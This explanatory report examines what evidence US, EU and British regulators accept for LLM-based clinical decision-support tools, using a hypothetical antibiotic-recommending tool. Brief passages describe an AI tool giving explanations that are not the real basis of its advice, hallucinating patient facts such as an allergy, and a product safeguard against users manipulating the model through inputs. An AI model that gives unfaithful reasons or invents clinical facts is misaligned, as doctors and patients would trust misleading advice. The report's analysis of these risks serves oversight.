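# What evidence of AI reasoning quality medical regulators accept for clinical decision-support tools

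## The regulators, the products and what they mean by evidence

Clinical decision-support tools are software that gives clinicians or patients information or recommendations about preventing, diagnosing or treating illness. Many are legally medical devices, like pacemakers and blood-glucose meters. Before selling a device, its maker usually needs evidence that it is safe and works, and an outside body usually has to accept that evidence. That body is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the United States, and an independent organisation working under public rules in the European Union and Great Britain. Legislators and regulators wrote most of those rules for predictable products, but a growing number of tools now run on large language models (LLMs), which write their advice as free text and can give different advice for repeated requests about the same patient.

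### An antibiotic tool

In a hypothetical example, a hospital buys software that reads the record of an adult with a suspected urinary infection and recommends an antibiotic and dose, with a few lines of reasons. A doctor sees the recommendation and decides whether to prescribe the drug. The company selling the tool rents a foundation model, which is a general-purpose language model that another company trained. It then adds written instructions for the model, a step that pulls allergies, kidney function and past laboratory results from the record, a copy of the hospital's prescribing guideline, and a filter that blocks some outputs.

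An LLM writes text one piece at a time. It takes in the instructions, the guideline and the patient's details as one long text and computes a probability for every word or part of a word that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the end and runs the calculation again on the longer text. Suppose that, where the drug's name belongs, the model gives nitrofurantoin a probability of 70%, trimethoprim 20% and other drugs the rest. Software that always picks the most likely candidate will write nitrofurantoin, while software that picks at random in proportion to the probabilities will write trimethoprim for about one in five identical requests. Makers can adjust how strongly the random choice favours the most likely candidate through a setting called temperature.

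The probabilities come from patterns in the text the supplier used to train the model. FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a briefing for the agency's outside advisers, points out that some of those patterns may have little to do with the clinical question. The same process can produce a hallucination, which is output that reads plausibly but is false or unsupported by its source. For example, the antibiotic tool might report a penicillin allergy that appears nowhere in the record.

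### Three meanings of "reasoning quality"

Someone who says a clinical decision-support tool reasons well may mean that its advice is right, that the reasons it gives are good, or that it treats the same case the same way each time. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others.

Right advice is the easiest to picture. For example, the tool names a drug, which either suits the patient or does not. Someone still has to decide what the correct answer is and explain how they reached it, which is hard when two competent doctors would prescribe differently.

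A tool's stated reasons have to be sound, and they also have to be the reasons that produced its advice. Suppose the patient's last urine culture grew bacteria resistant to trimethoprim. The tool correctly recommends nitrofurantoin but falsely explains that the patient is allergic to trimethoprim. A test that marks only the choice of drug would pass this answer. Now suppose the tool correctly cites the resistant culture, but the model would have recommended nitrofurantoin anyway because that drug is the most common answer in its training text. The explanation is true, but a doctor who reads it will expect the tool to take account of the next resistant culture, and it may not. An LLM generates its explanation by the same piece-by-piece prediction that produced the advice, so the explanation is not a record of the calculation. The FDA glossary lists free-text explanations as one form of explainability,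 alongside methods that estimate how much each input contributed to an output, although the two are very different for an LLM.

Equally accurate tools can also differ in consistency. Suppose two tools each score 90% on a test that runs every case once. One gets the same nine cases in ten right every time and always gets the tenth wrong, while the other has a 90% chance of getting any given case right. The single-run score would not show this difference. The first tool's errors are concentrated in particular kinds of patient, so testers have some chance of finding them and the maker can warn against use in those patients, whereas the second tool's errors could affect anyone. Removing the randomness in how a tool generates responses only partly helps because, as the FDA notes, slight rewording of a request can change the response, and two doctors will rarely write up the same history in the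 same words.

### Who decides

The FDA reviews devices itself, by one of three main routes. A 510(k) notification is for a low- to moderate-risk device that has a comparable device already on the market. The maker has to show substantial equivalence, meaning the new device is as safe and effective as the older one. A De Novo request is for a low- to moderate-risk device with no comparable device on the market. Premarket approval is for high-risk devices.

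The agency's general rule on evidence is section 860.7 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, or 21 CFR 860.7. It dates from 1978 and still stands in eCFR's *Medical Device Classification Procedures* (2026), the government's continuously updated online version of the code. Under this rule, as the FDA (2012) published it, a maker may submit any form of evidence, but the agency relies only on "valid scientific evidence". That term covers:

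- well-controlled investigations
- studies with only partial controls
- objective trials and other studies that lack a matched control group
- case histories that qualified experts have documented thoroughly
- reports of substantial experience with people using a device already on sale

Qualified experts must also be able to conclude from the evidence, fairly and responsibly, that there is reasonable assurance the device is safe and effective under its conditions of use. The FDA does not accept isolated case reports, random experience, reports with too little detail for scientific evaluation, or unsubstantiated opinions as evidence of safety or effectiveness. This would exclude a senior consultant's letter praising the antibiotic tool, or a few anecdotes about resistant infections it caught. The FDA may still use such material to identify a device whose safety or effectiveness is in doubt.

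The rule also defines "safe" and "effective". A device is safe if its probable benefits to health outweigh its probable risks when it is used for its intended purposes and comes with adequate directions and warnings. It is effective if it will give clinically significant results in a significant portion of the target population. Proof of effectiveness should come principally from well-controlled investigations, unless the FDA accepts other evidence as sufficient. These investigations need a clear objective, a sound method of choosing subjects, a comparison with a control, and steps to limit bias among subjects and observers.

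The 1978 rule also requires the device under test to be standardised in its design and performance, which is awkward for LLM products. If the supplier updates the foundation model halfway through a hospital study of the antibiotic tool, the maker may have tested two devices and gathered half the evidence it needs on each.

The list of valid evidence does not include software or benchmark scores (results on a fixed set of test questions), but nothing excludes them by name. A maker who wants to rely on a score would have to argue that the test behind it is one of the listed kinds of study, and that experts could responsibly draw a conclusion about patients from it.

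In the EU, independent organisations called notified bodies, rather than a central agency, assess ordinary devices under the Medical Device Regulation (MDR). National authorities designate and supervise these bodies. The maker assembles a technical file, the notified body assesses it and issues a certificate, and the maker then puts the CE mark on the product. For the lowest-risk devices, the maker generally declares conformity alone. The MDR's counterpart to valid scientific evidence is "clinical evidence", which means clinical data and the results of evaluating them, sufficient in amount and quality for a qualified judgement on whether the device is safe and delivers its intended benefit when used as the maker intended.

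Great Britain has a similar arrangement under an older law, the Medical Devices Regulations 2002. Approved bodies assess devices, and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) oversees them. British documents often shorten the law's name to "MDR 2002", but it is a different law from the EU's MDR. It is based on the EU directives that came before the MDR, while Northern Ireland follows the current EU regulations, as MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) explains.

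The British rules are changing. According to Latham & Watkins' *MHRA Publishes Draft Amendment to the UK Medical Devices Regulations*, a set of amendments is expected to be adopted in December 2026 and take effect in June 2027, subject to Parliament's approval. CE-marked devices can already be sold in Great Britain under transitional rules, and in October 2026 the government decided to make that recognition indefinite. The decision in effect shelves a plan to require a separate UK mark by 2030, according to Law (2026), in *UK government confirms indefinite EU CE mark recognition*. It still needs legislation, as EconoTimes' *UK Plans Indefinite Recognition for Eligible CE-Marked Medical Devices* (2026) reports. If Parliament agrees, the maker of the antibiotic tool could sell it to British hospitals with an EU certificate and no further British review before sale, so the notified body's view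 of the evidence would be decisive.

All three systems assess a finished product for a stated purpose, and none certifies a language model by itself. The intended purpose (the US term is "intended use") is the maker's statement of what the product does, for whom and in what setting. It determines whether the product is a device, how strictly the law treats it and what evidence the maker needs. A foundation model generally has no medical purpose of its own. The FDA gives the example of one foundation model used in both a product that finds tumour tissue in a biopsy image and a chatbot that discusses the pathology report. Evidence that the first product works would do little to show that the second does.

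So the maker of the antibiotic tool cannot rely only on the model supplier's results. The FDA has long held that a maker who uses bought-in software gives up control over how that software changes but remains responsible for the device. The agency took the same position on foundation models in its 2026 discussion paper, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). This responsibility is hard to meet in practice, because the maker may be unable to find out what data the supplier used or how it trained the model.

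### Which documents bind

Official documents on evidence differ in legal force. Laws such as 21 CFR 860.7, the EU's MDR and the 2002 Regulations bind the maker. Final guidance ranks below law. It gives a regulator's settled reading of what the law requires, and a maker may satisfy the law in another way, though it would be wise to prepare a justification. Guidance is also specific to a legal system. The MHRA observes that many makers deciding which product changes are significant consult newer guidance written for the EU's MDR, although the older guidance on the directives is what remains relevant in Great Britain.

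A discussion paper ranks even lower. The FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* in August 2026 to collect comments, and states that the paper does not convey even proposed expectations about evidence in future submissions. The 2024 briefing carries a similar disclaimer. Guidance can take years to follow such papers. Covington notes that the FDA issued a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but the main guidance came years later.

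Reports from a regulatory sandbox have the least force. A sandbox is a controlled setting in which companies and a regulator test how existing rules apply to new products. The MHRA's sandbox, the AI Airlock, began in April 2024 with a pilot of four case studies. The agency says its *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) is not formal guidance. A second phase ran from April 2025 to March 2026 with seven products chosen from 51 applications, and a third has funding for three years. The second-phase report recommends writing new guidance on several subjects, which suggests that the report itself does not fill the gap.

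The Airlock's findings also need some care because four of the seven second-phase products went through simulation exercises only, and each case study is a participant's exploration of its own product. The findings are still worth reading closely because they show how particular rules applied to particular LLM products. Most binding law on devices predates LLMs, and much of what regulators have written directly about LLMs is not binding.

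### Verification, validation and the regulator's question

Device makers test a product through verification, which checks that it meets its written specification, and validation, which checks that it meets its users' needs, for its intended purpose and in the conditions where they will use it. If the antibiotic tool's specification requires it never to recommend a drug on the patient's allergy list, verification means giving it records with allergies and checking the output. Validation means finding out whether hospital doctors with real patients and untidy records end up with suitable prescriptions. The tool could pass the allergy check and still fail validation if, for example, staff at that hospital record most allergies in free-text notes that the tool never receives.

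The term "validation" can mislead readers from machine learning, where it commonly means checking a model on held-back data while still tuning it. The FDA briefing does little to clarify the term, since it treats verification and validation as a single phase of development.

TORTUS, an Airlock product that turns a consultation into clinical notes, had a safeguard against users who try to manipulate the model through their inputs. In a virtual test environment, the safeguard worked as designed and significantly reduced the product's drift outside its intended scope. The MHRA reports that it had no significant effect on real consultations because real users were not trying to manipulate the model. A second safeguard, which removes hallucinated content, was effective in both settings. The virtual tests therefore had some value, but they could not show in advance which safeguard would matter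 in routine use.

A regulator asks whether a particular product is safe and effective for a particular use. Under 21 CFR 860.7, that means considering who will use the device, under what conditions, with what probable benefit against what probable harm, and how reliably it performs. Machine-learning researchers mostly ask which model scores higher. Because everyone runs the same test with fixed scoring, a difference between two models is meaningful even if the test is artificial. The maker of the antibiotic tool will also want to know which model scores higher when choosing a foundation model.

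If a new foundation model raises the score on a set of medical examination questions from 88% to 93%, the researcher has a result, but the assessor still does not know whether the antibiotic tool picks up poor kidney function from this hospital's records, what happens to patients in the cases it gets wrong, or whether a doctor would catch the mistake. Even good evidence on these points applies to only one version of one product and one stated purpose. If the maker extends the tool to pneumonia, the maker has to gather much of the evidence again.

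## Deciding whether the tool must be reviewed at all

The maker of the antibiotic tool has to satisfy a regulator only if the law treats the tool as a medical device. In the EU and Great Britain, an outside assessor reviews the evidence only if the device is in a high enough risk class. The same software could get a full review in one jurisdiction and none in another.

### The four US criteria

In December 2016 the US Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which took some software out of the legal definition of a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's guidance on how it reads that exclusion. A decision-support function falls outside the definition if it meets all four statutory criteria, which Covington lists:

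1. It is not intended to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from an in vitro diagnostic device (one that tests samples such as blood or urine), or a pattern or signal from a signal acquisition system.
2. It is intended to display, analyse or print medical information about a patient, or other medical information.
3. It is intended to support health professionals, or give them recommendations, about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
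4. It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on those recommendations when deciding about an individual patient.

The maker applies these criteria to its own product and does not need the FDA's agreement before selling it. A function that fails any one of them is a device. A version of the antibiotic tool that advised patients directly would fail the third criterion, no matter how clear its explanations were.

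The hospital version should meet the first two criteria easily. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) reports that the 2026 guidance distinguishes continuous or near-continuous measurement from readings taken at separate moments, such as routine vital signs, which generally do not count as a "pattern". The antibiotic tool reads finished laboratory results from the record. One of the FDA's examples of software it will not regulate takes a blood test result as an input, so using such results does not seem to disqualify a tool by itself.

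For the second criterion, the FDA's 2022 guidance accepted only information of the kind clinicians normally exchange in conversation. The 2026 version also accepts other information if well-understood and accepted sources support its relevance to the patient's care. Allergies, kidney function and urine cultures would qualify under either version.

### Showing the basis for a recommendation

Under the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling describe the inputs and the algorithm in plain language. In Gonzalez and Newberger's view, the 2022 guidance seemed to set disclosure requirements that were "virtually impossible to meet", especially for companies protecting proprietary methods. The 2026 version suggests summarising the general approach for the intended user, with the information most relevant to the decision first and more detail available as needed. The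 FDA also repeatedly says that the software's recommendations must rest on well-understood and accepted sources, such as clinical guidelines and peer-reviewed literature.

The antibiotic tool could do much of this on one screen by naming the drug, showing the last urine culture and kidney function result, and linking to the relevant passage of the hospital's guideline. A doctor could check each item in a minute or two. The idea behind the exclusion is that the doctor's own judgement is then the safeguard, much as when a doctor looks something up in a textbook.

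However, the criterion concerns what the maker intends the software to make possible, so the maker does not need a study showing that the displayed reasons are sound, that they produced the advice, or that doctors who read them catch mistakes. A tool that displays its reasons can therefore avoid FDA review, including the demand for valid scientific evidence, while an equally accurate tool that displays none must go through it.

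The maker still has to test the tool. According to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, the guidance gives software that lacks verification and validation as an example of a product that remains a device. But if the maker concludes that its tool is outside the device definition, it files no application, so the FDA does not examine the tests before the tool goes on sale.

The new guidance also leaves unclear what an LLM product would have to display. FDA commissioner Marty Makary presented it as a boost for AI, but it does not mention AI. Covington points out that it leaves open how AI products could meet the criteria and how the FDA will regulate newer ones, such as medical chatbots for clinicians. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA “Cuts Red Tape” on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency has so far asked whether the professional can understand the basis of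 a recommendation, whatever technique produced it. The maker of the antibiotic tool can truthfully say that a language model reads the record and the guideline and then writes a recommendation. That describes the method in plain language, but it would not help a doctor work out why the tool recommended this drug for this patient.

### What the FDA changed in January 2026

The FDA issued the current guidance on 6 January 2026, replacing the 2022 version. The most important change concerns software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list of options. Under the 2022 guidance, such software failed the third criterion, so a developer who wanted to stay outside FDA review seemed to need a list for every situation, even where only one treatment was right.

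The FDA now says it will exercise enforcement discretion where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Enforcement discretion means the agency chooses not to apply requirements it could apply. One of the FDA's examples resembles the antibiotic tool. Covington describes it as software that recommends a specific FDA-approved drug for a professional to consider, based on the patient's symptoms and medical history.

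Cooley says software that gives a single recommendation can now count as a non-device. Gonzalez and Newberger, like Covington, read the text as saying that such software still fails the third criterion but the FDA is choosing not to regulate it. Their reading fits the wording better. It also means the FDA could later reverse that choice without any change in the law, which is a risk for a company planning a product around it.

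The FDA made a similar concession for risk scores. It will not enforce device requirements against software that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking status, blood pressure and a blood test. The same software would need review if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours or used genetic data whose relevance had not been established. Gonzalez and Newberger note that the guidance sets no cutoff between "the next 24 hours" and "future."

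The guidance also does not define "clinically appropriate", which matters a great deal for antibiotics. Nitrofurantoin and trimethoprim might both suit one patient with a urinary infection, while a culture showing resistance to trimethoprim may leave only nitrofurantoin for the next. A tool that always names one drug would then fit the FDA's discretion for the second patient but not the first, even though the software is the same. The maker could avoid this problem by having the tool list every suitable drug.

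"Time-critical" is undefined too. The 2022 guidance used the third criterion to exclude software for time-critical decisions. The FDA has moved that limit to the fourth, reasoning that a professional in a hurry cannot independently review the basis for a recommendation. One example Cooley gives of software that remains a device is software whose recommendations need a response within 24 hours. Read literally, that could cover a lot of hospital prescribing for infections, because doctors often want to start treatment the same day.

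### The case for deregulation and the worry about automation bias

Makary said the revision would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". Critics of the 2022 guidance, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, had argued that the FDA was adding conditions not clearly in the statute and holding back useful software. They had a good point about single recommendations, because a rule that pushes developers to list inferior drugs beside the right one may make a tool's advice worse.

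Gonzalez and Newberger agree that the FDA has sometimes been too conservative about low-risk software. But they ask whether the agency has now put innovation ahead of patient safety to some extent, since unvalidated software that gives professionals risk scores or likely diagnoses may endanger patients. The FDA made the changes without first inviting public comment. Arnold & Porter suggests that changes this large normally require it and that skipping it could expose the guidance to a legal challenge. The firm adds that some may see the lack of comment as a sign that little has really changed. Covington sees no fundamental shift toward deregulation.

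The main safety worry is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough. Arnold & Porter reports that the FDA removed its discussion of the subject, but Gonzalez and Newberger quote the passage that now appears under the fourth criterion. There, the FDA tells makers it will consider how automated the software is and how urgent the decision is when judging whether a professional can really review the basis for the advice.

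Cooley objects that the FDA supports this concern with a single article from 2004, published by an aerospace institute before smartphones were common. The criticism of the sourcing is fair, but it does not show that the concern is wrong. Participants in the AI Airlock also said that users may check a product less carefully as it proves reliable, and the MHRA concluded that it may be inadequate to treat human oversight as a "fixed" safety control. That conclusion rests more on expert discussion than on measurements of doctors' behaviour. If it is right, the safeguard behind the fourth criterion is weakest for the most accurate tools, because a doctor who has seen two hundred good recommendations may not check the next one against the guideline.

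### Rule 11 in the EU

The EU has no equivalent of the fourth US criterion, so a maker cannot exempt a tool from the MDR by having it display its reasons. Software with a medical purpose for individual patients is generally a device, and Rule 11 of the MDR determines its class, from I (the lowest risk) through IIa and IIb to III.

Under Rule 11, software that provides information used for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in Class IIa. It moves up to Class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or lead to surgery, and to Class III if they could cause death or an irreversible deterioration. Software that monitors physiological processes is in Class IIa, or in Class IIb if it monitors vital signs whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger. All other software is in Class I. For comparison, NHS guidance gives ventilators as an example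 of Class IIb and pacemakers of Class III.

A notified body has to assess anything in Class IIa or above. Because decision-support software is meant to inform decisions about diagnosis or treatment, Rule 11 leaves very little of it in Class I.

Taken literally, the rule could put many products in Class III, because almost any bad medical decision could kill someone in rare circumstances. An untreated urinary infection, for example, can lead to fatal sepsis. The Medical Device Coordination Group, which brings together the EU's national authorities, addresses this in its guidance MDCG 2019-11, revised in June 2025. Its classification table combines the seriousness of the patient's situation with whether the software's information is used to treat or diagnose, to drive clinical management, or only to inform it. In a critical situation, these three uses put the software in Classes III, IIb and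 IIa respectively. In a serious situation, software used to treat or diagnose is in Class IIb and the rest is in Class IIa. In a non-serious situation, all of it is in Class IIa.

The antibiotic tool's class therefore depends on which patients the maker names in its intended purpose. For a simple bladder infection, Class IIa is reasonable. To keep the tool in Class IIa for hospital patients who could seriously deteriorate, the maker would have to argue that naming a drug drives management but does not amount to treatment, and a notified body might disagree and ask for Class IIb. If the tool covers patients with suspected sepsis, Class III becomes possible.

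These rules may change, but Rule 11 applies as it stands until a revision takes effect. The European Commission proposed a revision of the MDR in December 2025, and the reform was still under way in May 2026. Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026) predicts that AI-specific requirements will be added to the MDR itself, its implementing acts or guidance. Manufacturers also have more time to meet the EU's separate AI Act, but they will still have to comply with both laws.

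### Great Britain now and after reform

MHRA's *Medical devices regulations* lists medical decision-support software as a device, so the antibiotic tool is a device in Great Britain too. But the British rules have no equivalent of Rule 11. A tool of this kind is placed in a class above Class I mainly if it allows "direct diagnosis". According to MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop*, a device does this if it provides a diagnosis independently, provides decisive information for making one, or comes with claims that it can perform or support a clinician's diagnostic tasks.

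A tool that recommends a drug for an infection the doctor already suspects arguably does none of these things. It would then be in Class I, where the maker declares that the product complies and registers it, and no approved body looks at the clinical evidence. The Airlock's expert advisers pointed out that the process does not include a check of the intended-purpose statement either. If the tool also told the doctor whether the patient had a urinary infection, it would probably move to Class IIa.

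The MHRA has wanted to change this for years. Its *Chapter 10 Software as a Medical Device*, part of a 2021 consultation, proposed classifying software by the International Medical Device Regulators Forum's categories, which make the same distinction between critical, serious and non-serious situations. Taylor Wessing's *The current position of the MHRA on regulating software and AI* reports a plan to move such software up from Class I.

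It is unclear whether the amendments expected to take effect in June 2027 would do this for treatment software. MHRA says in its *Questionnaire on the Impacts of The Medical Devices (Amendment) Regulations 2026* (2026) that the new classification rules will match scrutiny more closely to risk, and Latham & Watkins reports that the draft rules expressly address software. However, the *Health Service Journal*'s *Revealed* reports that experts called the draft "a disgrace". According to Patient Safety Learning's summary (2026), software that diagnoses a condition could face more scrutiny under the draft than software that treats it. A company could self-certify a chatbot for treating severe mental illness, which would be in the same class as a walking stick. These accounts are compatible, because rules can address software in detail and still leave treatment software in the lowest class.

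The government-appointed National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which the MHRA launched in September 2025, published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. Its remit extends beyond devices to accountability, clinical practice and how health organisations govern AI (MHRA, *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare*, 2026). According to HTN, the Commission found that makers self-declare many AI products as Class I, which leaves a limited understanding of their risks and benefits. It said that some may need more oversight than self-registration before hospitals or clinics use them, and called for better ways to decide whether a product is a device and which class it belongs in.

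The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026 and set out first steps for each, according to the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026). Acceptance does not change the law, so a manufacturer classifying a product in December 2026 must still use the existing rules.

### The antibiotic tool in all three systems

Small changes to the antibiotic tool can alter how each regulatory system treats it. The table applies the current rules to four versions, all for hospital doctors. The tool is hypothetical, and an assessor could reasonably disagree with some entries.

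| Version of the tool | United States | EU | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists all suitable drugs for stable patients, with the test results and guideline text behind them | Probably not a device, if the decision is not time-critical | Class IIa | Class I |
| Names one drug even when several would suit | Device | Class IIa or IIb | Class I |
| Names one drug for suspected sepsis, for immediate use | Device | Class IIb or III | Class I |
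| Also concludes whether the patient has a urinary infection | Probably a device, unless FDA discretion applies | Class IIa or IIb | Probably Class IIa |

In the US, whether a tool must be reviewed depends heavily on how it presents its advice and how much time the doctor has. In the EU, it depends mostly on the harm the tool could cause. In Great Britain, the sepsis version stays in the lowest class even though its mistakes could kill, but if the tool also diagnoses stable patients, an approved body must assess it.

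The first version would need a notified body's certificate before sale in the EU, but might need no outside review in the US or Great Britain. Avoiding review in the US can be a disadvantage later in Great Britain. Under the draft British rules, an approved body assessing software in Class IIa or above could rely on a US clearance or approval, and would mainly check for differences between the two countries that affect safety. If the tool never counted as a device in the US, there would be no FDA decision to rely on.

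### Function counts for more than disclaimers

Because the need for review depends so much on a tool's intended purpose, a maker may be tempted to avoid review by changing the wording. It could call the antibiotic tool an "information aid" and add a line saying that the tool does not replace clinical judgement. An Airlock workshop in February 2026 tested how people respond to such wording, using products that included a health coach from Numan, a British digital healthcare provider.

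Numan currently presents Nu, the LLM coach in its weight-management service, as a wellness tool not covered by medical device law. The company wanted to add personalised explanations of users' blood test results and asked when that would make Nu a medical device. When workshop participants discussed intended purpose in the abstract, they treated disclaimers and specific wording as meaningful signs of a product's status. Once they saw concrete scenarios that specified the functions, user experience and clinical setting, they based their judgements far more on what the product did.

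Participants thought general advice on diet and exercise belonged in a wellness product, but they were less comfortable when Nu explained an individual's blood results. They also thought context could change the status of identical advice: a suggestion to walk 10,000 steps a day is ordinary lifestyle advice, but it might be medical advice for someone taking obesity medication. Phrasing also mattered somewhat, as participants were more inclined to see a medical function in "You have this disease" than in "You may have this disease".

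This was a discussion of planned features among invited experts and other stakeholders, so a maker cannot use it to predict how the MHRA would rule on a particular product. It suggests that a disclaimer would do little to exempt the antibiotic tool from review if the screen shows a named drug, a dose and a button to prescribe it. A disclaimer also cannot stop an LLM from producing text outside its stated purpose, as happened in the clinical notes produced by TORTUS, another Airlock product.

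The Numan case also showed how a product can gradually become a medical device. Clinician-reviewed blood results, a memory of earlier conversations and advice tailored to a condition might each look harmless when a company adds them one at a time. Participants who considered them together, within a clinical service, were more inclined to consider the product a medical device. The memory feature is especially hard to classify because a product can use the same stored history of symptoms and test results to personalise a conversation or to monitor a patient. The MHRA warns that regulators may not notice that shift until the product is in wide use, and suggests that periodically reviewing how features interact is more reliable than checking each addition separately.

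## Setting the claim, the comparison and the pass mark

If the maker of the antibiotic tool expects an outside assessor to review its evidence, it has to decide before running any tests what it is claiming, what it will compare the tool with and what result would count as a pass. If it decides after seeing the results, it can pick the comparison that makes the tool look best, and the assessor would have good reason to discount the outcome.

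### Turning the intended purpose into a plan

The maker might write that the tool "recommends an antibiotic and dose to hospital doctors treating adults with a suspected urinary infection, for the doctor to confirm before prescribing". The maker needs evidence for almost every phrase in that statement. "Adults" includes pregnant women and people in their nineties, so the maker must either test the tool on these groups or exclude them. The right "dose" often depends on kidney function, so the test must include enough patients with poor kidney function.

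The word "suspected" is easy to overlook, but it matters because some patients with a suspected infection turn out to have something else, and the best recommendation for them may be no antibiotic. Laboratory-confirmed infections are convenient for testing because the urine culture shows which drugs would work, but a test limited to them can't show whether the tool can recommend no antibiotic for patients who don't have an infection.

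Each additional claim about a tool needs its own evidence. The EU's main guidance on this subject is *Guidance on Clinical Evaluation (MDR) / Performance Evaluation (IVDR) of Medical Device Software* (2020), usually called MDCG 2020-1. It comes from MDCG, the group of national authorities that also wrote the EU's classification guidance, and advises assessing each indication and each claimed benefit individually. If the maker advertises that the tool also slows the spread of antibiotic resistance, evidence that it chooses drugs well for individual patients will not be enough to support that claim.

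Narrow claims are also easier to test. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation whose members include device makers and foundation model suppliers, asks the FDA in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) to evaluate specific clinical tasks and avoid broad claims of "competency". The Chamber has an interest in lighter regulation, but it is right about this. A test could clearly refute the claim that the antibiotic tool recommends drugs the hospital's guideline allows, but nobody could say what result would refute the claim that it "reasons like an infection specialist".

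### The EU's three parts of clinical evidence

The MDR does not prescribe a fixed amount of evidence. The maker has to specify and justify the level it considers necessary, given the device's characteristics and intended purpose. MDCG 2020-1 divides the evidence for software into three parts:

- **Valid clinical association** is the association between the software's output and a clinical condition or physiological state. It should be well founded or clinically accepted.
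- **Technical performance** is the software's ability to generate the intended output accurately and reliably from the input data.
- **Clinical performance** is the device's ability to achieve its intended purpose and so benefit patients, when people use it as the maker intended.

For the antibiotic tool, the maker could support a valid clinical association with published studies and guidelines showing that past cultures, allergies and kidney function should influence the choice of drug. To show technical performance, it could run the tool on records with known correct outputs, including repeated and reworded versions of the same record. According to Johner Institute's *Clinical evaluation of software*, makers usually use their verification and validation results for this. Clinical performance is whether the recommendations are right for the patients and doctors named in the intended purpose.

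When conventional software applies a hospital's guideline as fixed rules, evidence for the guideline is largely evidence for the software's output. An LLM may be given the guideline and still recommend a drug because that drug was common in its training text, so showing that the guideline is sound doesn't show that the LLM's recommendations follow from it.

The structure also has no separate part for assessing the quality of a tool's stated reasons. That assessment would fall under technical performance if the maker's specification lists the explanation as an intended output. If the specification lists only a drug and a dose, the maker could complete all three parts without anyone checking the explanation.

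Under MDCG 2020-1, the benefit of software may lie in providing accurate medical information, since the patient's outcome also depends on later decisions and treatments. Showing clinical performance therefore does not always require proof that patients recover faster. This is reasonable for a tool that only informs a doctor, but it makes the accuracy of the information more important.

The three parts are valid clinical association, analytical validation and clinical validation. They come from *Software as a Medical Device (SaMD)* (2017), or N41, a document from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), in which regulators from several countries agree on common principles. N41 also recommends independent review of the clinical evaluation for certain software, as an IMDRF presentation explained in September 2017.

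FDA's *Software as a Medical Device (SaMD)* (2017) was the agency's edition of IMDRF's N41. The FDA said then that it intended to consider the document's principles when developing its approach to software. It withdrew its edition in January 2026, the same month it revised its guidance on decision-support software. N41 is still final and the EU guidance that draws on it still stands, so a maker selling in the US and the EU can organise its evidence in three parts, but it can no longer present that structure to the FDA as the agency's current guidance.

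### The FDA's risk grid

The more harm a tool could do, the more evidence it should need. In a discussion paper published on 18 August 2026, the FDA described a possible way to judge this for generative AI devices, which produce new text or other content, as LLMs do. The FDA asks the public 26 questions in the paper, and says that the paper does not change policy or address whether the agency's existing legal powers would cover the approaches discussed.

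The FDA places each function of a device on a grid with two axes. One represents how independently the function acts, and the other the consequences of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Crowell's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four positions on the activity axis:

1. Non-directive information, such as a score for the risk of a future cardiovascular event.
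2. Action-directing information, such as a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care.
3. Action under a health professional's supervision.
4. Fully autonomous action.

A tool that only provides information can still rank high on the consequences axis. The FDA's examples put advice on hydrocortisone for poison ivy low on the grid and advice on adjusting a patient's insulin high, according to *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) by Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares device applications.

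The antibiotic tool would be action-directing, because it names a drug and dose for one patient. Softer wording probably would not change this. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) reports that the FDA thinks an output may become more directive as it becomes more specific or personalised, even if it avoids words such as "recommend". If the tool prepared a prescription for the doctor to sign, it would move to supervised action, and if it sent the order to the pharmacy itself, it would be fully autonomous.

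The tool's position on the other axis depends on its patients. The wrong drug will often give a stable patient with a bladder infection a few more days of symptoms and a second prescription, but it could kill a patient with suspected sepsis. Crowell reports that the FDA considers it less risky for a tool to autonomously prescribe antibiotics for confirmed strep throat than to start clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. The antibiotic tool for stable patients is closer to the strep case, but its patients' infections are only suspected, and a severe allergic reaction could still kill one of them.

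*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the grid to ISO 14971, the international standard for managing device risks, which considers the probability and severity of harm. The comparison is only partly right, because the activity axis reflects how likely a wrong output is to reach the patient uncorrected but does not measure how often the tool produces wrong outputs. A tool that is wrong once in ten cases would have the same position on the grid as one that is wrong once in a thousand, so the maker still has to measure the error rate.

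### What the grid leaves open

The FDA suggests that riskier devices could need more evidence. But Covington points out that the agency does not say how much testing it would expect in each region of the grid, or how the grid relates to the three US device classes, from Class I (low risk) to Class III (high risk). The maker of the antibiotic tool can describe it as action-directing with moderate consequences and still not know whether to test it on 150 cases or 15,000.

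The U.S. Chamber of Commerce thinks the positions are too vague. It says two makers could describe similar devices differently, and FDA reviewers would have no common standard for deciding between the descriptions. It asks for objective criteria and worked examples, and warns that sharp lines between categories would encourage makers to design around them.

The Chamber also does not want the grid to become a new classification system, since the law already determines a device's class. This need not conflict with Covington's complaint, because the FDA could explain how the grid affects the amount of testing within each class without changing the classes.

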